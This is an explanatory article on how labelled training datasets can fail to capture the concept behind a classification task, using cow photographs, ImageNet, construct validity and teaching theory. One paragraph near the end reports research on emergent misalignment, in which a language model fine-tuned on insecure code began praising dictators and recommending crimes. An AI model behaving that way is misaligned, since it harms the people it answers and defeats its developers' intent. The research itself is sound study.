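# How well training datasets capture the intended concept behind a classification task

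## What it means for a dataset to capture a concept

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might sort photographs into "cow" and "not cow", scanned papers into invoices and letters, or a chatbot's answers into honest and deceptive ones. The builders of most classifiers collect examples, label each one with its correct category, and run a training procedure that searches for a rule that reproduces those labels, rather than writing the rule by hand. The labeled examples are the training dataset. The dataset represents a category that the builders understand well enough in daily life but may never have put into words, and it can represent that category poorly even when every label is correct.

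A labelled example is an input paired with its category, which is called the label. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes MNIST, a small, famous dataset whose inputs are 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and whose labels are the digits 0 to 9. Its usual version has 60,000 training images and a test set of 10,000, held back to check whether the rule learned from the training images also works on new ones. In the source data, the training digits came from US Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups before splitting them again, so that both sets had the same blend of handwriting. In machine learning, training and test data are normally matched like this, which limits what a test can reveal.

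An early machine, the Perceptron, shows most clearly how little of the category enters the process. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it in 1957, and Hardt and Recht (2021) describe it in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. It had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. The machine multiplied each reading by a coefficient, added up the results, and put the image in class 1 if the sum was positive and in class −1 if not. Each time it misclassified a training image, it adjusted the coefficients slightly. If class 1 had been "cow", the concept of a cow would have entered the machine only as the number 1. Present-day networks have far more coefficients, and many start from earlier training on other data, but the labelled examples are still the main evidence of which grouping the builders want.

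Suppose a company wants a program that recognises cows. It collects 1,000 photographs with a cow and 1,000 without, all correctly labelled. Grass appears in 970 of the cow pictures and 50 of the others. The rule "grass means cow" therefore sorts 96% of the collection correctly, and it will score about the same on a test set drawn at random from that collection. But it will miss every cow in 100 photographs of cows on bare sand. A rule that detects the animal itself would score 100% on the original collection. That higher score could steer training toward the correct rule, but the two rules disagree on only 80 of the 2,000 pictures.

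In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. These photographs were hand-picked illustrations, so to measure the effect, the researchers trained a network to distinguish 15 kinds of animal in pictures from camera traps, which photograph wild animals automatically from a fixed spot. The network's error rate was 19% on new pictures from the spots it had trained on and 41% on pictures of the same species from other spots in the same region. Both results describe networks from 2018.

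A model can score well on an ordinary test without having learned the intended concept. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules can sort these images: by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three work well on new images with the same arrangement, so scores on those images can't show which rule a network has learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, their network dropped to random guessing because it had learned position. Most people would assume that shape was the intended concept, but the training images and labels fit all three rules equally well.

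### Why people resort to examples

When a category has a precise definition, it is simpler to program that definition directly. Triangles, for example, have necessary and sufficient conditions, which are conditions that every triangle meets and nothing else does. Few everyday categories have such conditions. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for what board games, card games and ball games all have in common. Not every game has a winner and a loser, since a child can play by throwing a ball at a wall and catching it. Chess and tennis both take skill, but of different kinds. Wittgenstein found overlapping similarities among games, which he called family resemblances because build, features and eye colour recur among relatives without any one of them being shared by the whole family.

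Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 psychology students to list the attributes of ordinary things from six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles, with 20 items in each. In four of the categories, exactly one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. Even the shared attributes mostly failed to define their categories. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of many other things. The items that shared the most attributes with the rest of their category were also the ones people rated as its best examples, or prototypes. People rated a chair, for instance, as a better example of furniture than a telephone. Someone who builds a dataset from the examples that come to mind first is therefore likely to collect prototypes such as chairs.

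The experiment does not prove that definitions are impossible. The students had only ninety seconds per item, and Rosch and Mervis grant that an ingenious philosopher can always invent a definition. "Cow" already has a biological one, but ancestry and anatomy do not help much in classifying a grid of pixels, and biology does not settle whether a photograph of a plastic cow should count. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solutions to complex problems are "mostly impossible to formalise", so people estimate them from examples.

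People explain words to each other by example remarkably well. Wittgenstein did not consider this an inferior method, because a general definition can be misunderstood too. The speaker intends the examples to be taken in a certain way, and listeners mostly take them that way because they already share a great deal with the speaker. The method can still fail. If one adult asks another to show the children a game, and the other teaches them to gamble with dice, the first can fairly object that they didn't mean that sort of game, even if they had never thought of dice. A training procedure gets the examples without the shared understanding, so the choice of examples matters far more.

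### From the intended concept to the learned rule

The intended concept is the category that the people who set a task have in mind, whether or not they have written it down. To turn it into a dataset, they need a written definition, a procedure for collecting inputs, and a question for the people who label them. Together, these three are the operationalisation of the concept. Social scientists have long worked in such stages, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies a version of their scheme to the datasets that researchers use to compare AI systems. This version moves from a loose background concept to a systematised one, then to a measuring instrument, and then to measurements. For a classifier, the process has four stages.

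| Link | In the cow task | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intended concept to written definition | "The photograph shows at least one live cow, bull or calf" | The wording leaves open whether a tail at the edge of the frame is enough |
| Written definition to collection procedure | Download what a photo site returns for "cow" | The site returns hardly any cows in barns, at night or on beaches |
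| Collection procedure to labelled examples | Workers answer "Is there a cow in this picture?" | A worker marks a brown horse as a cow |
| Labelled examples to learned rule | Training selects a rule that fits the labels | The rule responds to grass |

The four basic faults in a dataset are an unclear definition, missing kinds of example, wrong labels, and unintended cues. An unintended cue is a feature that predicts the label within the dataset but isn't part of the intended concept. Grass in the pictures, for example, causes errors at the last step, but it entered the dataset two steps earlier, when someone chose where to look for pictures.

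Definitions are often missing. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or none. A definition can also be clear but describe something other than the intended concept. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of the widely used UCR archive of time-series datasets, lists 52 whose labels differ from what the original study was investigating or whose original task was a toy problem. One contains traffic measurements that researchers had gathered to detect unusual events, and the archive's curators then labelled them by day of the week. That task is clearly defined, and the audit does not call such labels invalid in themselves, but a high score on it is not evidence that a model can detect unusual events.

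Collection failures are harder to notice because missing examples leave no trace in the files. Both searching for data and cleaning it can leave out relevant examples. *SoK* (2026), an audit of 13 public datasets of encrypted network traffic, identifies overly strict filtering as one of two main defects in how the datasets were built, and reports that such defects can hide a classifier's failures to recognise its targets.

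Wrong labels are the most familiar fault. *SwordBench* (2026), a test suite for image models, leaves out the public dataset MetaShift because several of its pictures labelled "dog" were found to contain no dog. Labels can also be wrong because of how pictures are grouped. In Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of over three million camera-trap pictures, Beery and colleagues point out that a single species label can cover a burst of up to ten frames. The animal may appear in only a few of them, so the rest are pictures of empty savanna labelled as an animal. Checking the labels (verification) can catch these errors because each is visible in a single picture. If a dataset shows cows only on grass, however, every label can be correct, so checking whether the examples together represent the concept (validation) is a separate job.

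Labelling also changes the definition, because labellers meet cases that nobody foresaw. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) describes labelling as often taking several rounds of training and adjustment, even in a discipline where researchers prefer to define their concepts first. Labels from the first round may then follow a different definition from labels in the third.

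Builders sometimes skip the first links and let the dataset define the task. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, regard this as the usual tendency in machine learning. They compare the result to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. If "cow" means whatever the 1,000 pictures have in common, the grass rule is hardly an error, because calling it one requires a concept of "cow" that exists apart from the pictures.

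### Construct validity

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with tests of attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a postulated attribute a construct and asked how anyone could show that a test measures it when there is no accepted standard to compare it with. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. The test could equally measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Its scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), which supports the anxiety interpretation. If the test measured ambition, its scores should correlate with vocational aims and social class, but they hardly do. The case for the anxiety interpretation rests on this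 whole pattern, including the absence of correlations that the theory does not predict, rather than on any single number.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is said to capture, and a labelled dataset is a measurement in this sense. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick named two main threats to it. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the concept, or its scores may also reflect things unrelated to the concept, as when clues in the wording let people answer correctly without the knowledge being tested. The first threat arises in a dataset when some kinds of example are missing, and the second when the examples contain unintended cues to the label. Messick held that both threats are present in every assessment.

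Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought this way of thinking to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness*, and one of their cases shows how a dataset of accurate records can still cause harm. Some American health programmes use a model to select patients with complex illnesses for extra help. The intended concept was the greatest need for care, but need is hard to observe, so the makers of many such models used the cost of care instead. Cost also depends on whether a patient can get treatment, so even accurate cost records can misrepresent need. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black, although the poorer average health of Black Americans would suggest a high share.

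A better score on held-back data would not by itself show that a model recognises cows. The score here is the share of test examples the model gets wrong. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) explains that this share is a fair estimate of the error on further data of the same kind if the test examples are numerous, independent of the model, and drawn independently at random from one population. A test of the grass rule can meet these conditions. With 500 random test pictures, the measured error would fall within about two percentage points of the true 4% in 95 out of 100 such samples. A claim about recognising cows requires further conditions: the task as posed must match the concept, the data must represent the classes adequately, and the score must reflect what counts as success. Evidence for these has to come from outside the test score, partly from argument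 about what the concept includes.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that validity is a matter of degree, and Messick argues that it belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test itself. The same 2,000 photographs may therefore be nearly adequate for one purpose and useless for another. If the cow classifier had learned the grass rule, it would report a cow in every empty field. It would therefore be useless to a farmer whose cameras all point at pasture, even though that farmer's cows will never stand on a beach.

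## Why single examples are easier to check than the whole dataset

Anyone can check a single label in a dataset by comparing the example with the definition of the category. There is no comparable procedure for the dataset as a whole. In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2020) attributes this difference to tasks usually having two descriptions. The intensional description states the task in words, such as "describe this image". The extensional description is the dataset itself, which lists inputs with their correct outputs.

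Verification means checking each pair in the dataset against the written statement of the task, and validation means arguing that the dataset as a whole exemplifies that task well. Schlangen imagines a dataset that pairs pictures of giraffes with accurate descriptions. Every pair passes verification, but the dataset is a poor example of image description in general, though perhaps a good one of giraffe image description. Verification has standard methods, while validation is, in Schlangen's words, "a less formalised process".

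A verifier needs only the definition and one example at a time, so a hundred people can share the work without seeing each other's portions. Validation can't be split up this way, because someone looking at a single giraffe picture can't tell whether the dataset also contains kitchens and football matches. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, asks which properties of an AI system are local, so that engineers can check them component by component, and which are global. Correct labelling is a local property of a dataset, while representing the concept is a global one. Verification can still be hard, for instance when competent readers disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, but they can all see the example they disagree about.

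Researchers can partially test a whole dataset by training a model without information that the task should require. Schlangen gives the example of a dataset of statements about pictures in which all the statements that mention giraffes are true and all the others are false. A model could score perfectly on it without looking at any picture. Similarly, models without access to the images did competitively on the first large dataset of questions about images, and other researchers later built a less biased version. This kind of test can expose a bad dataset, but a dataset that passes may still have other faults.

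### Rules that fit the same data

A little notation makes the problem exact. Let the dataset D consist of inputs x_1, ..., x_n with labels y_1, ..., y_n, where a label is 1 for "cow" and 0 for "not cow". A rule h assigns 1 or 0 to every possible input, including all the inputs that are not in the dataset. The rules consistent with the data are

V(D) = {h : h(x_i) = y_i for all i}.

Learning theorists call this set the version space.

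Suppose D contains 1,000 photographs of cows, all standing on grass, and 1,000 photographs without cows, some of which show empty meadows. All 2,000 labels are correct. The rule "grass means cow" is not in V(D), because it gives the wrong answer for the empty meadows. "Cow" is in V(D), but so is "cow on grass", because these two rules agree on every photograph in the collection. Adding a new labelled photograph (x, y) changes the set to

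V(D ∪ {(x, y)}) = {h in V(D) : h(x) = y},

which means that a photograph removes only the rules that get it wrong. Another million cows on grass would leave both rules in place, whereas one cow on a beach would remove "cow on grass". (In practice one beach photograph would hardly affect training, since "cow on grass" would still be right on 2,000 of 2,001 pictures, or 99.95%.)

If every possible rule counts as a candidate, V(D) is enormous. When n of N possible inputs are labelled, each unlabelled input could be 1 or 0, so V(D) contains 2^(N−n) rules. Ten inputs with eight labels leave four rules. A grid of 28 by 28 black or white pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, allows 2^784 different images, or about 10^236, so labelling 60,000 of them leaves almost all of them unlabelled. To get from labels to a single rule, a learner must assume something about which rules are plausible.

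### How many examples are enough

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied what happens when teacher and learner share such an assumption, in the form of a list C of possible concepts. The teacher knows the right concept and chooses the examples. A teaching sequence for a concept c is a series of labelled examples that leaves c as the only concept in C consistent with them. The teaching dimension of the list is

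TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c).

The teaching dimension is the number of examples needed to identify the hardest concept on a list of possible concepts when the examples are chosen as well as possible. Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for any learner that stays consistent with them, so that the teacher and learner can't use the examples as a secret code.

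In one of their cases, a large number of correct labels can still fail to identify the concept. There are t sealed boxes, at most one of which contains contraband, so the concept "contains contraband" has t + 1 possible versions: one for each box, and one that applies to nothing. If box 7 has the contraband, the single example "box 7, yes" is enough to teach the concept. If no box has any, the teacher has to label all t boxes, because each "no" rules out only one version. With 1,000 boxes, 999 correct "no" labels still leave open whether the last box contains contraband.

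An auditor who chooses which boxes to open can't do better, because the teaching dimension is also a lower bound on the number of questions about single items that a learner needs (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018, *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*). Outside knowledge does help. If everyone knows that some box contains contraband, "nothing" is ruled out and the teaching dimension falls from t to 1.

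This is a worst case, and it requires the learner to identify the concept exactly. A learner that is wrong about one box in 1,000 has an error rate of only 0.1% if all boxes are equally common. An unopened box becomes a serious problem when it stands for a kind of input that is common in use, such as cows in barns for a farmer who keeps cattle indoors.

The worst case also doesn't account for what a learner can infer from the teacher's choices. Zilles, Lange and colleagues observe in *Teaching Dimensions Based on Cooperative Learning* that a learner who trusts the teacher to be helpful could conclude from a single negative example that the category is empty, because a helpful teacher would have shown a positive example if there were one. For rules that require certain values for some of m yes-or-no attributes, the worst case falls from 2^m examples to two, so with ten attributes it falls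 from 1,024 to two. The teacher can, for instance, show two members of the category that agree only in the attributes that matter.

Most datasets, however, contain whatever examples were available, not ones chosen by a helpful teacher. An image search, for example, returns pictures that photographers happened to upload. If every cow in 1,000 downloaded pictures stood on grass, a learner that assumed a teacher had carefully chosen them would conclude that grass matters.

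### What a sample of labels can measure

Because verification works one example at a time, a random sample can stand in for the whole dataset. Suppose a checker draws 1,000 examples at random and finds 80 wrong labels. The estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7 percentage points either way. The formula contains the size of the sample but not the size of the dataset, so the same 1,000 checks serve equally well for 100,000 examples or 100 million. Other sampling designs can make the estimate cheaper still.

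The same sample gives no information about cows on beaches. If the dataset has none, no sample from it has any, so the checker finds nothing to mark as wrong. Checking all 100 million labels would not help. The checker needs data from outside the dataset, such as a fresh sample of inputs from the place where the classifier will be used. In a sample of 1,000, a kind of input that makes up 5% of the inputs there would appear about 50 times, but one that makes up 1 in 10,000 would be missing from about 90% of such samples.

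Another outside source is a list of the kinds of example that ought to be present, but such lists grow quickly. A builder might describe cow pictures by attributes such as whether there is grass, whether it is day, and whether the whole animal is visible. If there are k yes-or-no attributes, they have 2^k combinations, so ten attributes give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. A thousand photographs can cover at most about 0.1% of the combinations for twenty attributes. Many combinations are impossible or make no difference to the task, and methods for measuring coverage concentrate on the ones that matter. Someone still has to decide which ones matter, and an attribute that nobody thought of is missing from the list as well as from the data.

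### Checking a dataset with a logic solver

Some properties of a whole dataset are precise enough for a computer to prove. In September 2026, Park, Geißler and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame the Model, Verify the Data* with a program called Z3. Z3 is an SMT solver, which takes logical formulas, including formulas about numbers, and either finds values that make them all true, proves that no such values exist, or stops without an answer. The researchers translated two public tables, German Credit (1,000 records) and Bank Marketing (45,211 records), into formulas. They then added a formula for the property they wanted to check and ran the solver on a laptop with a ten-minute limit.

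Record-level properties constrain each record separately, while dataset-level properties constrain the collection. A dataset-level property can be an aggregate, such as a count, or it can relate records to each other or to the space of possible records. The times below are for 40,000 Bank Marketing records, with the formulas written in the most efficient way.

| Property | Type | Requirement | Time |
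|---|---|---|---|
| Range validity | Record-level | Every value of a feature lies between two limits | 13 seconds |
| Min-max normalisation | Record-level | Every rescaled value lies between −1 and 1 | 13 seconds |
| Class balance | Dataset-level, aggregate | Each label appears at least a minimum number of times | 0.4 seconds |
| Well-distributedness | Dataset-level, relational | No possible value is farther than a distance d from every record | Irregular, but within the limit |

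For class balance, each label must appear at least m/(l × B) times, where m is the number of records, l is the number of different labels, and B is a tolerance the user chooses. With 40,000 records, two labels and B = 2, the minimum is 10,000 appearances per label.

The fastest property to check in the table applies to the whole dataset, so checking a dataset does not always take longer than checking single records. The time depended heavily on how the researchers wrote the formula. When they wrote out the condition for every record instead of giving the solver a general formula to expand, the time for the class-balance check on German Credit fell from 103 seconds to 0.05.

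That method does not work for well-distributedness, because the property concerns every possible value, including values that no record has. It is also the property closest to coverage. If a bank's customers are aged 20 to 40 or 60 to 80 and d is five years, the check should fail, because age 50 is ten years from the nearest customer. In the first version of the test, the solver needed 0.6 seconds for 500 records, 586 seconds for 600 and 251 seconds for 700. Removing a square root from the formula raised the practical limit from 700 records to 10,000, and giving the solver only the relevant column raised it to 40,000.

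Even then, the check covers one feature at a time, so it would miss gaps in how features combine. For example, a dataset can contain customers of every age and every income but no old customers with low incomes. In earlier work by another group, the solver stopped immediately without solving the version with several features.

None of these checks establishes that the records represent the intended concept. Park and colleagues chose their properties with the European Union's AI Act in mind, which requires data for high-risk systems to be representative and complete. They note, however, that a solver can handle only the parts of such requirements that can be written as formulas. Checking range validity can catch an age of 430, but there is no comparable formula for "this photograph shows a cow". Someone also has to choose the features and the distance d.

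Wing describes a related circularity in proofs about trained models. A proof that a model will behave well on unseen data needs a specification of those data, which needs its own justification. She suggests checking the specification with separate statistical methods, or starting with one simple enough for a person to inspect and refining it step by step.

### Why learners prefer some rules to others

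Every learner is more likely to learn some rules in V(D) than others, because of its design or earlier training. The argument so far has treated these rules as equally likely. If the learner is most likely to learn the intended rule, a narrow dataset may be good enough even though it fits many rules.

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) gives the example of a rule that labels a number as positive if it is at least some threshold, say 5. Any finite set of examples leaves a gap between the largest negative number and the smallest positive one, and infinitely many thresholds fit in that gap. If a learner keeps every rule consistent with the examples, no finite set can teach it the rule, so the teaching dimension is infinite. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides, so two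 examples, 4.9 as negative and 5.1 as positive, are enough to teach it the right boundary. But the teacher has to know how the learner chooses a boundary and pick the examples accordingly.

People have strong preferences of this kind too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a few examples are usually enough to test whether someone understands a concept such as the haiku, because only a limited number of the countless possible misunderstandings occur in practice. If large pretrained models had the same preferences as people, a dataset that conveyed a concept to a person would probably convey it to a model. There is some evidence that their preferences are similar. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) cites a finding by Ellis that a language model trained on a large body of text predicts well which hypotheses people will consider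 in a rule-learning task. But when the model had to state its rules in words, it was less accurate than people on rules involving expressions like "any other object".

#### Equal scores, different rules

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, provide the main evidence against relying on the learner's inductive biases. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Those models may behave very differently on other data.

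Their simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the length of the illness in days. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day and a ten-day illness give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do a transmission rate of 0.4 and a five-day illness. Both pairs fit the early case numbers equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair and about 15% with the second.

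The researchers then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines arbitrary choices in training such as the starting coefficients. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images gave almost no indication of which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

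Pretraining helped but did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues ran the same test on 30 copies of a larger network pretrained on another huge image collection. Accuracy rose to 86.2% on ordinary images and 55.5% on pixelated ones, where the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points. But on images with altered contrast, the standard deviation rose from 0.8 points to 1.9.

In a third experiment, they pretrained the language model BERT five times, then fine-tuned (further trained) each version 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They also measured how strongly each model linked occupations to a gender, and compared this with the real share of women in those occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models relied on gender much more than others with nearly the same score.

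Random choices can matter this much only if the rules fit the data about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this case from datasets in which an unintended cue improves the score. In one skin-cancer dataset, for example, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions that they judged to be cancerous, so a model that used the ink did better than one that ignored it, and retraining with another seed would not fix the problem.

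#### What newer language models infer

Newer models have had far more pretraining, so we might expect them to pick the intended rule more reliably. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, using 200 training examples that fit two rules equally well. Each example had two numbers and an answer, such as 10 and 14 with the answer 12. "Add two to the first number" and "subtract two from the second" both fit every training example. For 17 and 5, however, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

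After ordinary fine-tuning, the language model Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule in 65.3% of such test cases and the second in 34.7%. Pretraining had given it a leaning, but a builder who intended the second rule would have got an accuracy of 34.7% from 200 flawless examples. Adding a sentence to each training example that said which number to use gave about 50% in both cases, when the researchers tested the model without that sentence. A different training method worked much better. It minimises

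L = L_0 + λ(L_+ − γL_−),

where L_0 is the model's usual error on the examples, L_+ is its error when a correct description of the rule comes first, and L_− is its error when a misleading description comes first. The numbers λ and γ set the weight of each part. The model therefore learns to give the recorded answer after the correct description and to avoid giving it after the misleading one. Accuracy rose to 96.3% when the first number was the intended one and to 100% when it was the second. A written statement of the task had supplied what the examples lacked.

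Llama 3.1 8B is a small model by current standards, and larger ones are better at inferring rules. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when the grids were written as numbers, compared with 73.0% for people who saw them as pictures.

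The researchers also asked for the rule in words, and the best models captured the intended idea considerably less often than people did. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but failed on the new grid. In another puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer using an unintended rule about how often each colour appeared. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model found the intended rule. When the models saw the grids as images, by contrast, they often described the intended rule but solved few puzzles.

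In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues published *ConceptARC at Scale*, a larger version of this kind of test with 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The researchers reviewed every puzzle by hand and repaired the 6.2% whose rule was inconsistent or whose examples were ambiguous. The best model solved 63.5% of the test grids on average, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. This pattern would appear if a model had learned a rule that only partly matches the intended one, but also if it made mistakes in applying the right rule. The study covered models with publicly available weights, so the strongest commercial models of 2026 may do better.

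#### Preferences that depend on earlier training

A learner's preferences also vary with the data and with what it has learned before. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports a result by Kawata and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer trained on low-diversity data tended to learn a shortcut based on the position of items, which failed on new kinds of input. When the training data was highly diverse, it learned to look items up by their content, which also worked on new kinds of input. Narrow datasets may therefore lead a learner to develop bad preferences, even though good preferences matter most when the data is narrow.

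Earlier training can have a similar influence. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes language models that went through two rounds of fine-tuning on different behaviours. The first round made them apply what they learned in the second more broadly, in contexts outside the training data. Two teams could therefore train different versions of a model on the same dataset, and the models could learn different rules.

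Pretraining can lead a model to learn a rule much broader than the examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. This largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a follow-up study, found a pattern of internal activity, already present before fine-tuning, that carried the broader misbehaviour. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning reduced the misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. A reviewer who checked each example against the description "insecure code" would have found nothing wrong.

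A network that has already seen cows in many settings may learn "cow" from 1,000 photographs of cows on grass. Whether it does depends on the network as well as the photographs, so nobody can tell by examining the dataset alone. The builder has to think of inputs where the rules the network might have learned give different answers, such as cows on sand, and test the trained model on them.

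## Writing down what the category includes

A written definition can settle questions that the examples leave open, such as whether an animal on sand still counts as a cow, but it can't settle everything, because it relies on words that also need defining. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, illustrates this with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Writing "person" instead includes them, but then "person" needs a definition, and the dictionary only offers "human".

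Annotators can work without resolving this regress because they already know what a person is. They need a text that leads different people to the same answer on the inputs they encounter. Auditors need the same text, because a label is an error only if it is wrong under the stated definition. If the definition doesn't cover plastic cows, an auditor can't tell whether labelling one "cow" is an error. Auditors sometimes have to write the criteria themselves, as they did for RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents.

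### Inclusions, exclusions and the cases between

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe how to define a category partially when a complete definition is out of reach. Let F(x) be the right answer for input x. A sufficient condition S guarantees membership, and a necessary condition N holds for every member:

S(x) ⇒ F(x) = yes

F(x) = yes ⇒ N(x)

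Their sufficient condition for a pedestrian is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture. Their necessary condition is a height of less than eight feet. Both conditions are highly likely to hold, but not certain. For instance, a mannequin meets the sufficient condition, so they also suggest rules about context, such as excluding figures in shop windows.

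Annotation guidelines can have the same structure, with a sufficient condition (S) for including an item and a necessary condition (N) that excludes any item failing it. An item that meets N but not S is a boundary case, and the guidelines need to say how to label it. In the cow task, S might be "the whole body of a live cow, bull or calf is in view" and N might be "the photograph shows at least part of such an animal". An empty meadow fails N, and a tail at the edge of the frame is a boundary case. The guidelines should also name things that fail N but look as if they belong, since annotators will hesitate over those too.

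| Case | Possible ruling | Why it needs one |
|---|---|---|
| A tail at the edge of the frame | "Cow" if the visible part is enough to identify the animal | Some annotators count any part, others only whole animals |
| Brown dots on a distant hillside | "Unsure"; leave the picture out of the training data | Only the surrounding pasture suggests that they are cows |
| A cow's reflection in a pond | "Cow", with a tick for "reflection" | The animal itself is out of view |
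| A plastic cow | "Not cow", with a tick for "depiction" | It looks like a member of the category |

A toy shop would make the opposite decision about plastic cows. The ticks make it possible to change a decision later without looking at every picture again.

Salay and Czarnecki also recommend writing down invariants, which are changes to the input that must not change the answer. If g is such a change, then F(g(x)) = F(x) for every x. Their examples include moving a pedestrian to another part of the image and adding snow. For cows, g could be "replace the grass with sand". This invariant rules out "cow on grass" as the meaning of the category, which 1,000 correctly labelled photographs of cows on grass could not do.

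Such conditions are harder for a program to apply than for a person. A formula for a standing pedestrian uses terms such as "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

### Categories that overlap

Category definitions that are reasonable individually can still conflict with each other. ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of the ImageNet photograph collection, takes its class definitions from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Its makers searched the web for pictures of each class and asked crowd workers to confirm that each picture showed the object.

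In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) looked for classes that conflict. They grouped the classes on which a strong image model made many errors, reviewed the groups by hand, and found 151 problematic classes in 48 groups, with four kinds of relation between the classes. Many of them later relabelled ImageNet's validation images, the 50,000 pictures on which researchers usually test models. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules they gave their annotators for these problematic classes.

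| Relation | Example | Rule in the relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| One class is a special case of another | Indian elephant, tusker | Choose the most specific class |
| One is part of another | Space bar, computer keyboard | Label both |
| Near-synonyms | Laptop, notebook computer | Choose either one consistently, and accept both when scoring models |
| The objects usually appear together | Microphone, stage | Label both |

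OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to class names, correctly classified 73.5% of the validation images in the problematic classes and 86.6% of those in the other classes. Overlap probably explains part of this gap. But the researchers chose the problematic classes because another model did badly on them, so a low score was to be expected.

Some definitions were too vague to apply. WordNet defines a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat" and a tabby as a grey or tawny cat mottled with black, but stripes can count as mottling. "Tiger cat" is also a name for several South American wildcats. The tiger cat class ended up with domestic cats, wildcats and tigers. OpenCLIP classified 57.2% of the class's training images as tabbies, 23.8% as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. The definition of "weasel" is so broad that it could include minks and polecats, which are separate classes. In other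 cases the definition was clear, but the collected images didn't match it. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the pictures in that class show sunglasses, which already had their own class.

One label can also cover two different things. *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification* (2022) points out that "dulcimer" is the name of two kinds of musical instrument, and ImageNet has pictures of both under that label. Expert knowledge helps with such cases, but the choice of categories can still be lopsided. Ecologists reviewed ImageNet's 269 classes of wild animals for *Bugs in the Data* (2022) and found that both the definitions and the images were strongly biased towards the United States.

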